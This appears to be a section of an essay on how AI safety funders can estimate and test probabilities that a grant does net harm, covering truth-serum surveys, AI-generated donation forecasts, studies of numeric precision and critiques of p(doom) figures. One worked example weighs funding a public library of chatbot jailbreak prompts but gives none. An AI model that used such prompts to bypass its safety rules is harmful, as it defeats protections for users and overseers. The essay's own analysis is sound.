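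A fund can look for shared optimism by including some questions whose answers it can check later. If a panel expects 16 of 20 grants to meet their first-year goals and only 9 do, the panel is probably too hopeful about other things as well. The fund can also ask respondents to predict the median answers of two groups, people who work on AI safety and informed critics. If the medians turn out to be 10% and 40%, the fund knows that a low figure from its own staff partly reflects whom it hired, though it doesn't know which group is right.

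### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a method in *Science* in 2004 that can reward unusual answers. In his Bayesian truth serum, each person picks an answer and predicts what share of the group will pick each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

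Suppose a fund asks 100 people whether a grant has more than a 25% chance of doing net harm, and what share of the group will say yes. Thirty say yes, but the average prediction was 15%. A "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers the grant dangerous will expect that view to be more common than their colleagues predict, and will therefore expect a higher score for stating it.

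Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Bayesian truth serum made people more honest in online surveys. But if all 100 respondents sincerely and wrongly believe that the grant is safe, the method can't reveal their mistake. It also needs a large group, because among five people, one changed answer moves the share giving that answer by 20 percentage points. And it gives a well-known critic little extra reward for calling the grant harmful, because everyone has already counted that answer in their predictions.

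A small fund can still use the idea without paying anyone, by privately asking each respondent how many colleagues they think put the probability of harm above 25%. If most people guess one or two and the true number is six out of 20, staff have been keeping their doubts to themselves.

### Forecasts for 18 donations

In August 2026 FutureSearch, which makes an AI forecasting tool, published its AI system's forecasts for 18 AI safety groups and projects that were seeking donations. The system ran an average of 78 web searches per proposal and did not contact the applicants. For each proposal, it estimated the probability of one outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested or all of it.

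| Organisation | Outcome | Nothing | Part | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US listed on its campaign statements | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Palisade Research | New findings cited in two congressional hearings or US government publications | 40% | 48% | 59% |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% | 49% |

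These forecasts are meant to separate what a donation causes from what merely accompanies it, which is difficult. For example, FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The answer was about 62% if the United States passed a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI models by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model gave the pause only a 1.5% chance, on the reasoning that Congress would act that fast only after some great shock. The higher estimate therefore reflected the shock, not disasters caused by the pause.

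For donations, FutureSearch tells its system to imagine advising the donor and to treat each amount as a separate hypothetical that includes how other funders would react. It claims the approach works when one person decides soon, supplies the context and can't easily reverse the decision. It says the approach is based on practice rather than theory.

Nobody will be able to check the estimated effects directly. The exercise produced 54 forecasts, but each donor gives only one amount, so at most 18 can be compared with an outcome. If ControlAI gets its $1 million and reaches 250 names, that would mildly support the 70% forecast. It would not test the 39% forecast, and the estimated effect of the donation is the difference between the two.

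All 18 outcomes are achievements, mostly that officials or other researchers sign, cite or use a group's work, so none of them could have measured harm. A donation that lowered the chance of success would have shown up as a negative effect, but failing to collect signatures is different from making the world more dangerous. A success that also did harm would have counted in the group's favour. For example, if ControlAI reached 250 names and also turned a major party against AI regulation, only the names would count. The company itself warned that the system gives too little weight to red flags that barely affect the chosen outcome.

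FutureSearch's published rationales focus on how rarely governments and laboratories credit outside work, and on who else would pay. For example, Timaeus has merged into a larger organisation, so one more donation would change little. A large estimated effect therefore shows that a donation would change something, but not necessarily for the better, since the groups most able to win over politicians may also be the most able to antagonise them.

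### A signpost for harm

For ControlAI, a donor could add the signpost below. It uses the same deadline and donation levels as the original forecast.

> By 31 December 2028, the leader or technology spokesperson of a party with at least 50 seats in the UK House of Commons commits the party to opposing binding limits on the most powerful AI systems, and names ControlAI or one of its statements as a reason.
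>
> The commitment must appear in the official record of Parliament, a party document or a signed article. A party that already held this position on 1 August 2026 does not count. A named judge with no ties to ControlAI or the donor decides.
>
> 1. How likely is this if the donor gives nothing? ___% If the donor gives $250,000? ___% If the donor gives $1 million? ___%
> 2. Suppose the donor gives $1 million. How likely is this if the donation does net harm? ___% If it does not? ___%

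The signpost requires the politician to name ControlAI because a party might oppose regulation for many other reasons. It will therefore miss cases in which the campaign annoys politicians who never mention ControlAI. The donor would need another signpost for a different route to harm, such as a law that leaves a few companies in control of AI.

Suppose respondents answer 1%, 2% and 4% to the first question. The full donation then raises the chance of 250 names by 31 percentage points and the chance of this backlash by 3 points. If these were the only effects that mattered, the donation would be worthwhile if the backlash was less than about ten times as bad as the names were good.

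If no party leader or spokesperson has done this by the end of 2028, the donor will have learned little. Suppose the donor starts with a 30% probability of net harm and expects the signpost in 20% of harmful cases and 2% of the others. Its absence lowers the probability of harm only from 30% to 26%.

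## Whether stating a number improves the judgment or lends false authority to intuition

Most probabilities of net harm will never be scored, but a fund still has to choose between writing "20%" and "unlikely to do harm" in its memo to the board. The number looks more careful, but if a reviewer came up with it in ten seconds, the board may trust it more than it should.

### What words lose

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman, Baker and colleagues use the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* to show the harm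 vague wording can do.

"Unlikely to do harm" can mislead a board in the same way. According to one review, people take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, but on a seven-step scale that American intelligence analysts have used, it means 29% to 42%. Suppose a reviewer believes the probability of harm is 35% and writes "unlikely", and the board reads this as 16%. If the harm would be three times the benefit, the break-even probability is 25%, so the board will approve the grant even though the reviewer's 35% counts against it.

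*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood probability terms more accurately when the definitions were based on evidence of how readers use them. But even a perfectly understood term covers a range of probabilities. The US Director of National Intelligence's 2015 scale uses "unlikely" for anything from 20% to 45%, which includes the break-even point in this example.

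Numbers also let a fund check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, as with the questions about a whole portfolio. If a respondent answers those questions with "unlikely" and "quite possible", the fund can't tell whether the answers conflict.

In a post, Karnofsky argues more broadly for what he calls the "Bayesian mindset", the habit of putting probabilities on uncertain claims and choosing roughly by expected value. The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* quotes him as hoping this will help people see where they disagree and learn from each other. He calls himself an enthusiastic advocate, but describes the mindset as an early-stage idea and an experiment rather than the correct way to make decisions.

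### What rounding costs

If reviewers' numbers are no more informative than words, rounding them to a few broad categories should not make them less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 volunteers in the US intelligence tournament that began in 2011. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into two, three or seven equal categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much the Brier score rose.

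| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters, but the largest percentages exaggerate the loss. They are averages of the percentage change in score on each question, and superforecasters had very low (good) scores on easy questions. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% makes the score about twelve times as high, though both forecasts are good. On the median question, rounding to seven categories raised superforecasters' scores by 10%.

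An untrained reviewer's choice between 22% and 26% therefore probably carries little information, while the choice between 10% and 40% may carry a lot. Very low answers need particular caution. A reviewer's "1%" may be no better than "somewhere under 14%", since for forecasters as a whole, rounding answers below 14% to the middle of that range made them slightly more accurate on the median question.

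Volunteers who had more practice, received an hour of training or worked in a group tended to be better at making fine distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy, which is encouraging for a fund whose reviewers dislike mathematics. But the forecasts were made an average of only 76 days before the questions closed, and every question had a clear answer. The volunteers also gave all their answers as numbers, so the study measures the loss from rounding and can't show whether people think better in numbers or in words.

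### How numbers changed officials' judgments

Intelligence agencies have long defended vague language by arguing that numbers would make guesses look rigorous. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants read about proposed actions such as a mission to rescue hostages from a compound in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and others that there was a 65% chance. Participants given the number were less supportive of acting, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers lent false authority. Among online participants, support was 0.45 points lower on a seven-point scale. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage scenario, support was 4.52 with the number and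 5.33 without it, while support for waiting for more information was 4.11 with the number and 3.14 without it. In the main sample of 208 officials, who saw three scenarios, support was only 0.10 points lower with the number, a difference that could easily be chance.

Part of this caution may come from how the words were translated into numbers. In the hostage scenario, one group read that the mission was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, and the other read that there was a 35% chance it would. If the first group took "unlikely" to mean about 16%, as people usually do, it thought it was approving a safer mission than the second group did. The scenario did show all seven terms in order, which should have reduced the difference. Participants also read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information, so the experiment is weaker evidence about memos that give a board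 a bare "20%" without that warning.

Participants had more trouble writing numbers than reading them. In the second experiment, they gave probabilities for 35 statements about world affairs, using either percentages or the seven terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used the terms, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. Other ways of converting the terms into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. The more accurate half of participants showed no significant gap.

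Someone who would have called harm "very unlikely" may write "2%" when they have to enter a number on a form, and then approve a grant because of that number. Training may reduce this problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the judgments of national security officials, in research involving 1,894 of them. But as with other calibration training, nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to judgments of net harm.

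### No reference class and no theory

The best-known criticism of numerical probability estimates in this field concerns the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One basis for a probability is past frequency. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Human extinction from AI has no reference class, because no past event resembles it closely enough. Another basis is a reliable theory, such as the physics that lets astronomers estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from how often small ones do. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and government. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal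 judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions can't settle who is right, because it hardly reflects how people handle rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling which is better from their average Brier scores would take around a trillion forecasts. This overstates the difficulty, because an evaluator could instead count how many of the events forecast at 1% happened. That would take about 2,600 such forecasts, by the formula used earlier for resolved grants. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, because nobody has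 anywhere near 2,600 resolved cases of possible human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how policymakers use the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Even some people who give these estimates agree that the numbers have little basis. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, puts the probability at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

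Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position in their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They decline to put probabilities on their own view and offer testable predictions. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the capacity to cope with harm when it comes. They warn against "the false comfort of prediction" in a guide to the essay.

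Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful for policy. She disclosed that she works for Metaculus, which runs a forecasting site. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' subjective judgment may be the best evidence available, but thinks analysts can express uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

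Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about estimates of extinction risk, a fund can't avoid the problem by using words instead of numbers. They write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). This judgment of net harm also lacks a reference class or tested theory, and the word "likely" doesn't show how confident they are. One commenter similarly asked how they could be confident about the effect of restrictions if uncertainty was so great.

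### Anchoring, overconfidence and the optimizer's curse

In *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, Michael Aird (2020) examines the problems that using numbers can cause in practice and asks, for each one, whether judgment without numbers does any better.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Aird quotes Jason Schukraft, who studied whether invertebrates can feel and refused to publish probabilities because they would "steal the show". Readers would remember the figure for ants and forget the pages of doubt around it. Karnofsky's quick answer to an interviewer turned into "49%" in much the same way. Aird thinks this objection is stronger against publishing a number than against using one privately. A fund can use a figure to compare grants without publishing it, and can reduce anchoring among its staff by collecting their answers privately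 before anyone makes a recommendation.

Another objection is that stating a number makes people forget how little they know, so they do too little research. Aird thinks numbers could either reduce or increase research. People can attach wide ranges to their figures, and they need figures to calculate the value of more research. In the experiment with officials, readers who saw numbers were more willing to wait for information.

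The optimizer's curse affects anyone who picks the best-looking option from a list. Suppose a fund has 20 applications, and a perfectly informed judge would give each a 20% probability of harm. The fund's reviewer makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 11% on average, so if the fund chooses that grant, it will think the grant is unusually safe. The effect is larger when the estimates are more uncertain. If the reviewer knows less about policy campaigns than about technical research, a campaign is more likely to look safest by mistake.

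A fund that ranks applications by gut feeling will also favour the ones it has overrated, but a fund that uses numbers can at least measure the error. In this example, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first answer would give the chosen grant 20% on average, and the fund should use that figure.

Intuition beats calculation in some settings. Aird retells the story of a fire lieutenant who felt uneasy in a burning house and ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, and the lieutenant had noticed, without knowing why it mattered, that the room was too hot and too quiet. A formula would probably have left out the quiet. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein think such intuition develops only where cues reliably predict what happens next and people get quick, clear feedback. Grantmakers who judge net harm have neither, so a feeling that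 a grant is safe deserves no more trust than a guess that it has a 10% chance of being net harmful.

### When people are assigning probabilities to the wrong things

In an essay replying to Karnofsky, The Violet Hour gives the example of someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is. This person could assign probabilities to their confused ideas about the game, but would do better to ask what everyone is doing. The Violet Hour thinks people who work on the long-term future often assign probabilities too early, and then treat a disagreement about how the world works as a disagreement about the value of a parameter.

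In the licensing session, five probabilities alone would have left the group mistaken about why the lawyer objected.

The essay's sharper example is the Future Fund, a grantmaker that gave money to reduce existential risks and depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that hardly anyone connected with the fund had foreseen the danger to it, and he doubted that such people could predict existential risks. The writer Scott Alexander mocked this argument, comparing it to distrusting a climatologist who failed to predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. The Violet Hour sides mostly with Cowen, because a climatologist uses a detailed model of one subject, while these funders claim to compare risks of every kind. One collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of AI risk, but it does show that a funder can put numbers on many dangers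 and omit an important one.

According to the essay, a forecast about the distant future is trustworthy when the forecasters are well calibrated on near-term events, someone understands why they are, and the distant events work in a similar way. Forecasts of net harm don't meet even the first condition, because nobody has a track record of predicting it.

### Which side a judgment of net harm falls on

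The two sides mostly rely on different kinds of question. The evidence for numbers comes from questions that closed within months and had clear answers. The objections are strongest where there are no similar past cases and nobody will learn the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and say even forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision-makers. The Violet Hour accepts probabilities for wars over the next year or so.

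A probability of net harm usually combines both kinds of question. In the licensing session, the 26% probability of harm depended partly on a 28% chance that the campaign would make licensing partisan. A respondent can compare that estimate with earlier campaigns and will learn within a few years whether licensing became partisan. The 26% also depended on an 80% probability of harm if licensing became partisan, which nobody will ever check. If the 28% was right but the 80% should have been 40%, the total would be 15%, below the break-even point of 25%, and the fund should make the grant. Outcomes that look observable can also be hard to judge. Friedman notes that in national security the boundary between success and failure is often subjective.

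The memo should therefore give the 28% and the 80% separately, and say which of them anyone can check. The combined 26% is still useful inside the fund, which has to make a decision. If the fund approves the campaign because the risks seem "acceptable", it is acting as though the probability of harm were below 25%, even if nobody writes that down. A legislator deciding whether to restrict other people's freedom has more reason to ask for a justification that sceptics could accept, and a fund's 26% is not one.

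### Four tests for a stated number

An outside observer often can't tell whether a probability of harm is right, but can find out whether stating it made any difference. The tests below need only the fund's dated records and a little of the respondents' time.

Before asking for the probability that a grant would be net harmful, the fund should record the probability at which it would refuse, along with its estimate of the harm relative to the benefit. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk makes setting a threshold the first step of a risk assessment, because a probability of doom matters only for particular decisions. If the fund hasn't recorded its estimate of the harm, someone who wants the grant can respond to an answer of 30% by cutting that estimate from three times the benefit to twice, which raises the break-even probability from 25% to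 33%.

A stated probability should change when the evidence does, so respondents should say in advance what would change their answer and by how much. A result that is three times as likely if the grant is harmful as if it isn't should raise 10% to 25%. An irrelevant fact, such as a colleague's estimate for a different grant, should leave the answer unchanged. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports that new evidence over the previous year raised the figure only modestly. Most of the increase had other causes, chiefly a decision that an earlier method of adjusting the figure was "completely wrong". This suggests that the two decimal places mean very little.

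**Does the same person give a similar number weeks later?** The fund should ask again without showing the first answer, and mix the grant with several others to make that answer harder to recall. Suppose five people's answers each vary independently from month to month with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their average then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the average is typically 20%, this variation alone will push it above a 25% threshold about one time in eight. Someone who writes 10% for every grant would pass this test, so passing it means little without the previous test.

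One check on a stated probability is whether two people who split the question into parts, without seeing each other's work, reach similar answers. They must combine uncertain figures in the same way, because the method can change the result. For example, if a step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the ordinary average is about 26% but the geometric mean is 7%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, arrives at a risk of catastrophe of only about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. A fund that wants an expected value, however, needs the ordinary average. Agreement is also weak evidence if both people learned about the subject from the same report.

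### A number that passes

Suppose a fund is considering spending $200,000 on a public library of prompts that make chatbots ignore their safety rules. Before anyone gives a probability, the fund records that any net harm would be about twice as large as the benefit if the library helped, so it will refuse to fund the library if the probability of net harm is above 33%.

A security researcher estimates a 50% chance that companies will leave the weaknesses open for months. She puts the probability of harm at 70% if they do and 10% if they don't, which makes 40% overall. She writes that she would lower the 50% to 20% if most of the companies showed they had fixed earlier problems quickly. The programme officer asks five companies, and four send records of repairs within a month. Her overall estimate of harm falls to 22%.

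Four weeks later she assesses this grant again, along with nine others in one sitting, and gives it 25%. A colleague who hasn't seen her work starts by considering the attackers instead. He estimates a 15% chance that the library will give criminals something they couldn't find elsewhere. He puts the probability of harm at 90% if it does and 12% if it doesn't, which gives 24% overall. The fund makes the grant, which it would have refused at 40%. The researcher and her colleague could still be making the same mistake, but the fund used the number to work out what to ask the companies, and the answer changed its decision.

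### A number that fails

The director of another fund wants to spend $500,000 on television advertisements about extinction from AI. His memo gives a 10% probability of net harm. No threshold is on file, and when a board member asks for one, the director says he would have refused at 30%.

The director agrees that a fall in support for regulation would be three times as likely if the campaign were harmful, and the fund then shows one advertisement in one city. Support falls, so his probability of harm should rise from 10% to 25%, but he leaves it unchanged and says the poll was too small. A month later, when he rates the same campaign in a batch of other grants, he gives it 35%. A colleague points out that this is over his limit, and he decides that the harm would be milder than he had thought and raises the limit to 40%. When he breaks the question into parts, he gets 15%, while his colleague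 gets 45%.

The fund should take the 10% out of the memo and show the board the poll and both breakdowns instead, because the board would have approved the advertisements whatever the figure was. The advertisements may still be a good idea. If the breakdowns differ because the colleague expects the advertisements to alienate one party's voters, the fund can test them in a second city, with a larger poll, before paying for the rest.
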